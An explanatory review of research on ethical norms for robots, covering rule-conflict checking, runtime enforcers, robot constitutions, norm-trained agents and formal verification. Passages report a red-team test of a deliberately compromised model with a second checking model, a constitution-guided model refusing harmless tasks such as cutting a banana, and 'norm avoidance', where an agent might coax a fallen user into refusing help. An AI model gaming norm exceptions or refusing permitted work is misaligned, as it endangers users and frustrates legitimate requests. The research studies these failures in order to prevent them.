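The manual review had missed all 20 situational conflicts. Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in its rule set, so it would arise only in unusual circumstances. Software is well suited to finding such cases because people reading a list of rules tend to imagine typical days.

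Insufficiency was the most common issue and the only one that produced false alarms, which came from concerns that the experts had worded too generally. The experts had to discuss whether a gap was genuine, debating, for example, whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. The tool finds only gaps that correspond to a concern someone has written, so it could not have found a danger that nobody on the team had considered.

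The experts usually repaired an issue by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%). They also defined 15 new events or measures, much as ALMI's designers did to detect whether the user is responsive. The experts had not worked on the tool, but they were all co-authors of the paper, so their favourable opinion of the tool is weak evidence.

They wanted more help with repairs. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that leaves irrelevant measures out of its explanations. For one ALMI conflict, it shows three measures instead of 15. Four practitioners each resolved issues faster with the new version, but they used the two versions on different case studies, and the new one also saved them typing by completing rules automatically. The new version helped less with gaps. For the forest drone, it listed nine rules that might be relevant, and reading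 them was almost as much work as reading the whole set.

### Help from language models

Feng and colleagues used language models to find connections that people leave unstated. In one example, a low battery triggers two rules, one to mute notifications and another to send the user a warning. The checker finds no conflict because the rules don't state that muting stops the warning. They asked GPT-4 to suggest such connections, used logical rules to remove suggestions that contradicted each other, and had experts review the rest.

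For the same nine systems, the model suggested 103 connections, and most of the experts agreed with 53 of them. Adding these revealed six new vacuous conflicts and seven new redundancies, all genuine. The earlier evaluation had found no vacuous conflicts because it treated related events as independent. About half the suggestions were wrong, and a wrong one could create a false conflict or hide a real gap, so the experts' review was essential. This tool does not suggest repairs.

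*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to propose repairs. Suppose one rule requires the robot to call support within two minutes of a fall, while another forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The pairwise checker reports a trace containing the fall, the emergency level and a long row of tocks (time steps), which most lawyers would find meaningless. SLEEC-LLM gives the language model this trace, the rules and a description of the robot. The model then describes the conflict in plain English and suggests two repairs, which might involve changing, merging or removing a rule.

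Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool, with 25 minutes for each task. One group used it on ALMI's rules and the other on the forest drone's, and each then repaired the other set without it. Both groups fixed all four faulty rules with the tool, in 12.5 and 25 minutes, but ran out of time after fixing two without it. The experts found the explanations helpful, but some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors.

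The study used one group per task, so it cannot separate the tool's effect from differences between the groups. It also counted a repair as successful if the conflict disappeared. For the smoke and fall rules, deleting the user's right to refuse would remove the conflict just as well as shortening the ban. Rerunning the checker would not reveal the loss unless someone had written a fact stating that the robot must be able to respect a refusal.

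### Who should settle a conflict between values

The sensor network studied by Silva Junior and colleagues shows how a repair can remove a protection. LEGOS-SLEEC found a situational conflict between two of the network's rules. The system must carry out outdoor tracking of the patient's vital signs within 300 seconds of its start, but must not carry it out once she has switched to partial monitoring. If she switches while tracking is under way, the system cannot follow both rules.

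The team kept the sensors running with anonymized data and deleted the rule that stopped outdoor tracking. The researchers had also described the option of continuing to collect the data but not using it for the time being. Deleting the rule removed the conflict, but that rule was the only one of the two that protected the patient's choice. The checker can detect that two rules conflict, but not whose interests each rule protects.

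In their 2025 article on normative conflicts, Townsend and colleagues want the people affected to take part in such decisions before the robot is in use. They map each decision on a decision ladder, a diagram from psychology that divides a decision into stages of processing information and comparing options, and then write the outcome as a rule with exceptions. When someone refuses medication, for instance, the map would show where the robot needs information about how critical and urgent the dose is.

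Townsend and colleagues also ask participants to imagine being behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows which position in society they will occupy. They cite experiments in which people who reasoned this way were more likely to favour the worst-off. For the ALMI robot, a participant could be a confused user, a clear-headed one who dislikes fuss, or a neighbour in the flat upstairs. Most would probably agree that a refusal should not stop the robot from reporting a fire, because the neighbour is also in danger. They might still disagree about how long the robot should respect a refusal after a fall. Townsend and colleagues claim that their method gets people to choose deliberately and explain their choice, but not that it finds the morally correct answer.

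Some researchers automate more of the decision. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes choosing a general policy for ranking norms and having software use it to decide which norms to keep, change or remove. This also happens before deployment, so the robot does not have to reason about norms while it works. But a general policy can give odd results for particular rules. If newer norms outranked older ones, whether the robot reported a fire would depend on whether the smoke rule was newer than the fall rule.

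Software could also predict what the user would want. In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) built a model that chooses whichever commitment best supports the user's values. In a study of 396 people, information about their values improved the model's predictions of how they wanted to resolve conflicts over sharing their location. A similar model might help when a fallen user cannot answer, but a wrong guess would matter far more than in location sharing. Her values would not settle the smoke conflict, because it also affects her neighbours.

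Users can make some of these choices themselves. If the designers leave the length of the ban open until installation, the user and her carers can decide how long a refusal stops the robot from calling. Any period shorter than two minutes avoids a clash with a smoke alarm that follows the fall. If she wanted four minutes, the designers would have to either give the smoke rule priority while the robot is running or let the robot wait longer before reporting smoke, which would put her neighbours at greater risk.

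## How a robot applies rules while it runs

A consistent set of rules has no effect until software connects it to the robot's sensors and motors. The software has to work out what is happening, decide what the norms require and change the robot's next action in time. Some designs predict how much harm each action would do. Others run the written rules alongside the robot's main program. Still others give norms to a learned model as instructions or training signals.

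### Simulating the consequences of each action

An ethical governor is a component that examines the actions open to a robot and removes the less ethical ones. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and his colleagues built an early one, which they named a consequence engine. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe how it works. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates every available action using a model of the robot and its surroundings. It gives the human and the robot separate scores for each outcome: 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. A simple test then selects the actions:

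- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, allow the safe actions.
- Otherwise, allow only the action or actions with the least harmful outcome for the human.

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has three options:

| Robot's action | Human's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to its goal | 10 | 0 |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 |
| Move into the person's path | 4 | 4 |

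The engine allows only the last action. The robot normally has to avoid collisions, but here a collision prevents a worse harm.

If the actions differ in how safe they are for the human, the test ignores the robot's score. The robot would therefore drive into the hole itself to spare someone a bump. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that they could verify it. Their version adds up the scores of all the people affected. With the scores above, three collisions total 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole rather than bump into three. Designers can change the scores, but they have to think of such cases first.

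Winfield's team tested the idea with e-pucks, small robots that stood in for both the robot and the humans. Their program replaced the simple test with a weighted sum of the distance to the robot's goal, the danger to the robot, the danger to the "humans" and how close the robot would come to them. The robot never fell into the hole, and it always diverted a single "human". When two "humans" were heading for the hole, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended partly on which one moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

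Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, abandoned the weighted sum in a later design because it made decisions hard to understand and verify. They used Asimov's three laws as a familiar test case, without recommending them. In order of priority, a robot must protect humans from harm, obey orders and protect itself. The design works in five steps:

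1. The robot's main program proposes tasks, such as walking to object A or object B.
2. A simulation predicts the paths of the robot and the human for each task. It measures how close each of them would come to danger and how close the robot would get to its objective.
3. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more. Each one sends the robot to a point where it could intercept the human.
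4. A decision module compares the tasks under the first law. It moves on to the next law only if the tasks tie, and two tasks tie if both pass a set threshold.
5. The robot starts the best task, and the whole process repeats about once a second.

The planner matters because a robot whose governor only removes options cannot rescue anyone if its main program never proposes a rescue. Winfield's team had avoided this problem by treating every square of a small grid as a possible destination, which would be impractical in a home.

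Bremner and colleagues tried the design on two NAO humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe. They report one representative trial for each situation:

| Situation | What the robot did | Deciding law |
|---|---|---|
| The "human" stands still, and the robot's own goal is A | Walked to B | Self-protection |
| The "human" stands still and orders the robot to A | Walked to A | Obedience |
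| The "human" walks towards A, and the robot's own goal is B | Intercepted the "human", then walked to B | Human safety |
| The "human" walks towards A and has ordered the robot to A | Intercepted the "human", then walked to A | Human safety, then obedience |

Changing the danger thresholds can change which rule determines the robot's choice. In the third situation, two interception points kept the "human" safe. With thresholds of 1.5 metres, both points were too dangerous for the robot, so it chose the one further from A. The researchers then reduced the thresholds to 1 metre and added a rule for breaking ties. Both points now counted as safe for the robot, and it chose the one closer to A because it would have longer to wait there before the "human" arrived.

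The design fails if its predictions are wrong. The simulation assumes that people walk in straight lines towards objects, do not know which ones are dangerous, and stop when the robot comes within half a metre. The robot made one decision per second, and the "human" moved only 2 centimetres in that time. A person walking slowly would cover about a metre.

These laws would also cause a problem in a care robot, because they treat a person's wishes as orders, which rank below her safety. If the simulation predicted that a fallen user would come to harm without help, the robot would call for help at once, even if she had refused it. To give her the minute that the ALMI rule allows, designers would have to add a way to measure her autonomy and decide when it outranks safety.

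### Running the rules alongside the robot's program

An enforcer applies the rules directly, without predicting consequences. In April 2026, De Sanctis and colleagues published one in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, using the rehabilitation robot described earlier. The enforcer is separate from the robot's main program and runs in a loop. If a patient stops exercising early, for example, the loop works like this:

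1. **Monitor.** Software turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "not exercising" and "fewer repetitions than expected".
2. **Analyse.** When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the rules on the current conditions to find out which clauses apply.
3. **Plan.** The rules return an obligation, here to encourage the patient, along with any delay, deadline or fallback.
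4. **Execute.** The enforcer translates the obligation into tasks. The robot's main program carries them out in place of whatever it had planned, once it reaches a state in which it can safely change what it is doing.

The rules are written as an abstract state machine, a program that reads its inputs at each step and updates its outputs using if–then rules. Each SLEEC rule becomes a chain of conditions in which at most one clause can apply. Designers can also declare that two obligations, such as opening and closing a door, must never hold at the same time, and check that the rules comply before using them.

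The enforcer runs the rules again whenever a condition changes. Because the user answers some time after a fall, this would suit ALMI's rule about falls better than the tock-CSP translation, which reads the user's assent only once.

Because the rules are in a separate file on a server, staff can upload a new version while the robot is working. A rehabilitation centre could drop a rule or add an exception for one patient without changing the robot's main program. If a new rule depended on information that the monitor does not supply, such as whether a visitor is in the room, engineers would also have to extend the monitor to supply it. The published experiments do not test changing the rules while the robot is running.

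### Measurements of the enforcer

The researchers generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions in the nine rules and worked out which obligations should follow in each. The enforcer produced the expected obligations in all 750.

The tests ran partly on a TurtleBot 4, a small robot with a low-powered computer, but software simulated its sensor readings and actions. The enforcer itself ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi. The researchers measured the time from a change in conditions to the arrival of the obligation at the robot:

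| Measurement | Time |
|---|---|
| Average delay | 76.1 ms |
| Delay in 99% of cases | 93 ms or less |
| Longest delay | 104 ms |
| Average time spent running the rules themselves | 1.68 ms |

A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when a robot has four minutes to call for help. The researchers also ran 5,500 tests on 110 artificial sets of rules, with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule. The time spent running the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. For a set about as large as the biggest in a published collection, with 39 rules, the time averaged only 15 milliseconds.

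The perfect score shows that the software applies the rules as written. The test does not check whether the sensors supply correct conditions or whether the rules are good. For example, if the order of the exceptions makes the robot encourage an injured patient, the test would count that as correct.

The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics. ARI showed the patient an exercise and, in another situation, asked on its screen how to proceed. The demonstration covered only this rule and included no compliance rate. The version on ARI did not implement time limits, so it could not guarantee the minute's rest that the rule gives the patient. ALMI's three rules would be even harder to run on ARI, because they all contain deadlines.

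According to the paper, a system can end up acting unethically and be unable to recover if it has no rules, if its rules do not cover the situation, or if it does not carry out its obligations. The enforcer cannot ensure by itself that obligations are carried out, because it relies on the robot's main program to act. In the test set-up, a lost Wi-Fi connection would also have stopped obligations from reaching the robot.

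### Constitutions for robots

An enforcer needs someone to define every condition in advance, but a language model can read a rule in ordinary English and judge whether it applies to what the camera shows. Developers put a list of such rules, called a robot constitution, at the start of the model's instructions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared 339 constitutions.

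To check an instruction, the model receives it along with the constitution, an image and a description of the situation. It determines whether the instruction violates the constitution, gives a reason, suggests a safer alternative and cites the relevant entry. In one example, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The model finds a violation, cites an entry about fire and electrical hazards, and suggests turning off the stove first.

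The researchers had models write many of the rules. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One model proposed a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot, and another edited it into the picture. The first model then wrote instructions for the scene and rules to prevent the harmful ones. A merging program added a rule to the constitution only if no existing rule already covered it or conflicted with it.

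In another process, a model searched for exceptions to a rule. It generated a situation in which the rule gave a bad result, amended the rule to deal with it, and repeated this several times. For instance, Asimov's first law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead. Townsend and colleagues add "unless" clauses in a similar way, but here a model generates the exceptions. The researchers say that people should review every constitution before a robot uses it.

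They tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark with questions based on edited images, American hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The score is the share of instructions on which the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with people about whether the instruction was undesirable. In a second test, to imitate a model that an attacker has compromised, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly.

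| Constitution | Normal model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines based on the idea of a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The researchers' main result, 84.3%, is the average of the two scores in the last row. For a normal model, the long constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, and the two-line constitution improved it slightly more. Part of this gain may come from the wording of the question, because the model without a constitution had to judge whether an instruction was "undesirable", which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule. The long constitution helped far more when the model was compromised, since a specific rule leaves less room for a distorted sense of good and bad. But it has almost 300,000 characters,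 about as many as a short novel, so few people would review it carefully, and reading it slows the model down. A constitution of 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%.

The model can also misapply a good rule. During live video calls, it objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg because it should not harm living things. The researchers regard the objection to cutting the banana as a failure of common sense, and whether to cut the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

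Sermanet and colleagues also propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check by giving a second model seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the first model into giving a dangerous command. The second model caught every dangerous command with some constitutions, and also with no constitution when it was prompted to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. In this small test, having a second model check the commands may have mattered more than giving it a constitution.

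### Norms as training signals

Designers can also use norms only during training, so the robot does not consult them while it runs. Alcaraz describes such a system in his March 2026 thesis. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a model of the arguments the stakeholder would make about when a norm applies.

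After each action, a component called the judge combines the avatars' arguments. In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi stops on a city road to pick up a customer, although a norm forbids stopping there. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception. The avatar for law enforcement replies that a parking space is available nearby, which defeats the exception. The norm therefore applies, and the judge sends the taxi a violation signal of −1. If the taxi had complied, or if the exception had held, the signal would have been 0.

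The taxi learns to predict its future reward and its future violations separately. When it has to choose, it keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and takes the one among them with the highest expected reward:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| **Drive on at 50 km/h** | **60** | **0** |
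| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

Alcaraz keeps predicted reward separate from predicted violations because a large enough reward could otherwise outweigh any penalty for breaking a norm. If every action breaks a norm, the taxi still acts, choosing the one with the fewest expected violations. He also describes a looser version with a margin of tolerance. With a margin of 0.3, the agent would accept 0.2 expected violations to get a reward of 15 instead of 10. The margin helps when the predictions are slightly inaccurate, but it also lets the agent accept a small risk of a violation for more reward.

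The robot doesn't need the avatars after training, so the stakeholders can keep their arguments private. An operator can switch some of the norms on or off, because the agent trains with them both on and off. Adding a new norm requires retraining the agent, whereas staff can upload one to De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer. Alcaraz's test environments were far simpler than a home. The basic one was a simulated grid of 100 squares with three norms.

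Exceptions create another risk, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent may learn to create the conditions under which a norm no longer applies. Suppose a care robot earned reward for housework and lost time whenever it called for help. It might learn to ask a fallen user "You're all right, aren't you?", because it has no duty to call if the user refuses help. It would comply with the rule while defeating its purpose, much like an agent that exploits a loophole in its reward. Alcaraz's thesis proposes ways to reduce this behaviour.

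### Unwritten social norms

Nobody can write down every custom of a household, and an enforcer can apply only written norms. Learned models might be able to apply unwritten ones, since they have absorbed many customs from their training data. Three benchmarks test whether they can. EgoNormia and NormAct use familiar customs, while *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented ones that a model cannot already know.

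| Benchmark | Task | Models | Result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoNormia (2025) | Watch a video, then choose the best next action and the best reason for it | Models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 | Best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash: 53.7% | Humans: 92.4% |
| NormAct (June 2026) | Plan an everyday task in a simulated scene, with no mention of the norm | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro | All three together: goal reached in 67.4% of trials, norm followed in 24.7% | A plan that reaches the goal and follows the norm exists for every scene |
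| NormGym (November 2026) | Work out a hidden norm from other agents' behaviour, then complete tasks without breaking it | Seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best model: 55.3% | The best human result for each of 25 norms, from 50 participants |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores describe only the models named, not the best that AI can do now. The percentages also measure different things, so they cannot be compared across rows.

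Models seem to fail the first two benchmarks for different reasons. Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 EgoNormia questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. Zhao and colleagues found that a lack of general knowledge about norms was not the main obstacle in NormAct. They gave Gemini 3 Pro either a description of the relevant objects and their positions or five general norms from a large collection. The description improved compliance more, although it mentioned no norm.

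The difference probably comes from the tasks. An EgoNormia question asks for the most appropriate action, which makes it clear that norms are relevant, so the model only has to decide which one matters most. In NormAct, the model receives an ordinary goal, such as reaching the other side of a road, and has to identify without prompting that a norm applies. A care robot's job is more like NormAct, because someone who asks it for a glass of water won't also tell it to knock before coming in.

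NormGym tests whether a newcomer can work out a hidden norm, as a robot might have to on its first day in an unfamiliar care home. The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated place, such as a café, among agents that follow the norm. A red cross appears on any agent that breaks it. The 50 norms cover where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they queue and how they share seats or doors. The newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is, and the researchers then test the newcomer in new situations. To succeed, it must complete both of its goals without breaking the norm.

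The models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving a red cross, but they learned little from watching other agents obey or break the norm. A care robot with this weakness would have to offend residents before it learned to behave, whereas a new member of staff could learn by watching a colleague get told off. Li and colleagues found that further training helped only a little.

### Tracing an action back to a rule and a value

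Suppose a user falls and refuses help, but the robot calls for help anyway. If her daughter asks why, the answer depends on which design the robot uses.

| Design | Which rule did the robot apply? | Which value did the rule serve? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted consequence engine | None; the action had the highest total | Only the separate terms of the sum could show this |
| Ranked laws (Bremner and colleagues) | The first law on which the options differed | The value behind that law, such as human safety |
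| Enforcer (De Sanctis and colleagues) | The clause whose conditions held | The principles that designers assigned to the clause |
| Constitution | The entry that the model cites, which may not be the real reason | Only what the entry itself states |
| Trained agent (Alcaraz) | None that the agent can identify | Unknown, though the avatars show whose arguments prevailed |

Bremner and colleagues' robot keeps the most direct record of its choice. Its "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, logs the positions, the options, their measurements, the comparisons between them and the time of each entry. The daughter could learn from this log that the robot compared calling with waiting and that calling scored better on human safety, but not whether the predicted harm was realistic.

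An investigator can rerun the enforcer's rules on the recorded conditions to see which clause applies. This requires the version of the rules in force at the time, since staff may have replaced it. If the rerun shows that the robot treated the user as unresponsive, the investigator knows to check the microphone. The value comes from the labels that designers attached to each clause, so it shows what they intended the clause to do.

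A robot with a constitution can give the daughter a fluent explanation of its verdict, but the same model writes both. The model agreed with people on 83.6% of ASIMOV instructions without any constitution, so it would probably have reached many of its verdicts without the entries it cited. An investigator could test this by deleting the cited entry and running the model again. If the verdict stayed the same, the model didn't need that entry to reach it, although another entry might have had the same effect.

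The choices of Alcaraz's agent are the hardest to explain. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out whether a norm applied and whether the agent broke it. But this doesn't explain why the agent chose the action, because it was only following its predictions of reward and violations. The basic version also combines violations of all the norms into one signal, so the agent never learns which norm it broke. Alcaraz suggests sending a separate signal for each norm, which would let investigators see which violation the agent had expected.

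Designers can combine these methods. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer works with any kind of main program, including a learned one. A care robot could therefore use a language model for everyday manners and an enforcer for falls, fires and consent. Investigators could then trace every action that the enforcer imposed to a clause and its principles. They would have only the language model's explanation for anything it did on its own, such as entering the bedroom without knocking.

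## Verifying a robot's design against its rules

The researchers who built the enforcer for the rehabilitation robot tested it on 750 random cases, a small sample of what a robot might encounter. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case that a model of the robot allows, and engineers can do it before building the robot.

### Model checking

Model checking starts with a model that defines every way a system can behave, and a property written in formal logic, such as "the robot always calls for help within four minutes of a fall, unless the user refuses". A program explores every possible execution of the model. If one breaks the property, the program returns it as a counterexample; otherwise, the property holds for the model. The number of executions can grow very quickly, which engineers call state explosion. For example, five yes-or-no measures have 32 possible combinations,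 which produce more than a million sequences over four successive decisions. Models therefore have to leave out a lot of detail.

Some tools check the program itself instead of a model of it. Java Pathfinder analyses every execution path of a Java program. Dennis and colleagues used a version adapted to software agents in their 2015 work on the consequence engine. Checking the program directly avoids mismatches between model and program, but the program must still run in a simulated world, which can be wrong.

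*Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of property to check in an ethical reasoning system. The first is whether the implementation follows its ethical theory, for instance by always choosing the least unethical action according to that theory. The second is whether the rules produce the right answer in situations where that answer is known. A robot that perfectly follows badly chosen rules would pass the first check but fail the second.

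### Ranked ethical policies

Dennis and Fisher define an ethical principle, written Eφ, to mean that the agent considers it unethical to make the statement φ false or allow it to be false. For example, φ could be "nobody is harmed". An ethical policy is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each one. The ranking covers every pair of principles and allows ties. The agent prefers the plan that violates the fewest principles, considering both number and gravity.

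In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent that selects plans in this way and proved that it chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof doesn't guarantee that an acceptable plan is available or that the agent's beliefs are true.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a newer program that also ranks principles. In its example, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respecting autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares two actions by counting each one's violations level by level from the top, and the first level where the counts differ decides. The numbers only set the order, so life doesn't count twice as much as truthfulness.

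Suppose a user has fallen and refuses help. If the robot predicts serious harm unless it calls for help, staying silent violates a principle at level 90 and calling violates none at that level, so the robot calls. If it predicts no serious harm, it compares the actions at level 70, where calling violates her autonomy, so it stays silent. This approach doesn't need a written exception for emergencies, whereas the SLEEC language does. When the robot calls, the record still shows that calling violated her autonomy, even though it was the better option. If two actions have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports that the policy does not determine which to choose.

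### Proofs about governors

Bremner and colleagues' robot controller compares tasks using Asimov's laws. They describe it as the first whose ethical reasoning has been formally verified. They checked the decision module separately from the rest of the robot, replacing the simulator with a test program that supplied every possible comparison between two or three tasks.

For each law and each pair of tasks, there are three possibilities: the first task is better, the second is better, or they tie. Two tasks and three laws give 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives up to 19,683 combinations. The model checker confirmed, for example, that if the module chose a task that violated the third law (self-protection), every alternative violated the first or second law.

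Comparisons between tasks would make no sense if task A were safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue that their comparisons never form such a loop, provided that real-world distances are consistent, so that if one position is closer to danger than a second, and the second is closer than a third, the first is also closer than the third.

The proof covers the robot's decisions given what it believes, not the accuracy of the simulator or the merits of Asimov's laws. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world will always do the right thing, and aim instead to prove that it acts for the right reasons.

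The 2015 study by Dennis and colleagues shows how hard it is to prove claims about outcomes. They rebuilt the consequence engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares, because the checker needs a finite number of states. The grid had a hole in the middle, and two simulated humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards it at every step. They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach.

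Dennis and colleagues did prove the narrower claim that a human never fell in if the robot believed that this human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. This result was partly luck, because the robot might have had to abandon one human if both had been in danger and within reach. That never happened in this grid because the robot's first move always took it to the same corner, and the hole then blocked the path to the second human whenever both were in danger. They note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares.

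### Scenarios with a known answer

To check the rules, engineers need situations in which people agree on the right action. Dennis and Fisher give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harming people as the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property.

| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
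| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

A model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft behaved as the researchers wanted. For instance, it landed on the road only if no empty field was available. However, the policy does not distinguish between the road and the field with power lines, because landing on either violates the same principle. An engineer who thought the power lines were more dangerous would have to add a principle or split the existing one.

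This method cannot settle real dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it, in which case it will kill one. People disagree about whether to divert it, and small changes in the description change their judgements. Engineers can still prove that a robot applies its chosen theory to such a case, but they have no agreed answer to check the theory against.

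### The smart home that would not evacuate

The smart-home controller mentioned earlier failed in a situation where the right answer was obvious. It ran on Juno, a system introduced by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. The controller could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Its model of a night-time fire contained this causal chain:

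1. If the controller turns on the lights, the lights are on.
2. If the lights are on, people can see.
3. If people can see and the controller attempts an evacuation, they leave the house.
4. If they leave the house, they are safe.

With the utilities given earlier (−1 for "lights on" and +10 for "people are safe"), doing both scores 9. Turning on the lights alone scores −1, and the other two options score 0, because nobody can find the way out in the dark.

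The doctrine of double effect requires more than a positive total. The controller tested five conditions, with these results for turning on the lights and evacuating:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | Met |
| No intended consequence is bad | Not met: the model lists "lights on" as intended |
| At least one intended consequence is good | Unclear: the intended result is that people leave, and the simplified model gives this no utility |
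| No bad consequence is a means to a good one | Not met: people need the lights on to reach safety |
| The total utility is positive | Met: −1 + 10 = 9 |

To decide whether one thing is a means to another, the controller tests whether the second would still happen without the first. Without the lights, people cannot see, so they don't leave and are not safe. The lights are therefore a cause of their safety. Dennis and Fisher blame this condition for the failure, although the published model also breaks the condition about intended consequences.

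The other three options also fail because none has a positive total. Taken literally, the conditions forbid everything the controller could do in a night-time fire, including doing nothing. During the day, people can see without the lights, so this obstacle disappears. A test with a daytime fire could easily have missed the problem. The researchers therefore tried to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day or other background conditions.

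The designers of Juno could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 would then apply to the electricity used, which does not help anyone to see, and "lights on" would be neutral. The total would still be 9 and everybody's values would stay the same, but nothing bad would be a means to safety.

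Stakeholders could easily have approved this faulty model, although some researchers argue that if stakeholders can read a system's values and approve them, the system is correct by construction and needs no further verification. Stakeholders would have been more likely to object if asked to approve the resulting behaviour: "In a fire at night, the house will not evacuate you." Model checking can produce such statements for them to review, but people still have to choose the situations and recognise a bad answer.

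### Checking a design against SLEEC rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues verify designs written in RoboChart, a graphical language that describes a robot's control software as state machines with time limits. In a state machine, the robot is always in one state, such as "idle" or "dressing the user", and events move it to another. Conformance checking has three steps:

1. Software translates the RoboChart design into tock-CSP, the timed process algebra also used for the rules.
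2. The model checker FDR compares the design with one rule at a time, looking for a trace of the design that the rule does not allow.
3. If there is such a trace, FDR returns it as a counterexample. If not, the design conforms to the rule.

The events the rule mentions must happen in an order and at times the rule allows. The design may also do things the rule does not mention, such as fetching pasta.

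Ordinary notions of conformance do not work well for measures, which are facts that a robot reads when it needs them. Calinescu and colleagues explain that these notions cannot distinguish a robot's actions to carry out its job from its actions to perceive its surroundings. An ordinary comparison would treat each reading as an action that has to match the rule, but a rule may depend on the temperature, for example, without requiring the robot to have its own thermometer.

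In the tock-CSP translation of one rule for the firefighting drone, the drone starts its camera, checks whether a person is nearby and then reads the temperature. In the drone's design, it reads the temperature before starting the camera. An ordinary comparison would reject the design because the order differs, even if the drone always responded correctly. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore allow the design to include extra readings and to take readings in a different order. They require only that the design reads the measures the rule uses, and that the rule and the design are compared with the same values.

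The check uses the last value the robot read for each measure. It therefore gives little assurance that a reading is recent enough to trust, which matters for measures such as consent. One of the unsolved problems Calinescu and colleagues list is how often a robot should refresh each measure.

### A late call for help

Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for the ALMI robot in which the engineers had accidentally given finishing the current task priority over responding to an emergency. They checked it against the rule that the robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding the user on the floor. The tool returned a counterexample that begins at mealtime. The user is not occupied, so the robot tells her about her meal and starts fetching ingredients. Then she falls:

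| Time steps after the fall | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects the user on the floor but keeps fetching ingredients |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | It finds that she assents and calls emergency support |

Each step is one minute, so after five steps more than four minutes have passed, and possibly almost six, depending on when the fall happened between steps. The robot has therefore broken the rule. It would also break the repaired version, because the user assents and the exception for refusals does not apply.

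Each part of this design might work on its own. The robot detects the fall, asks for assent and makes the call, but it starts too late. Engineers can see from the trace that the robot spent three steps on the ingredients and two more before the call. If it dropped the ingredients at once and still took two steps before calling, it would be in time.

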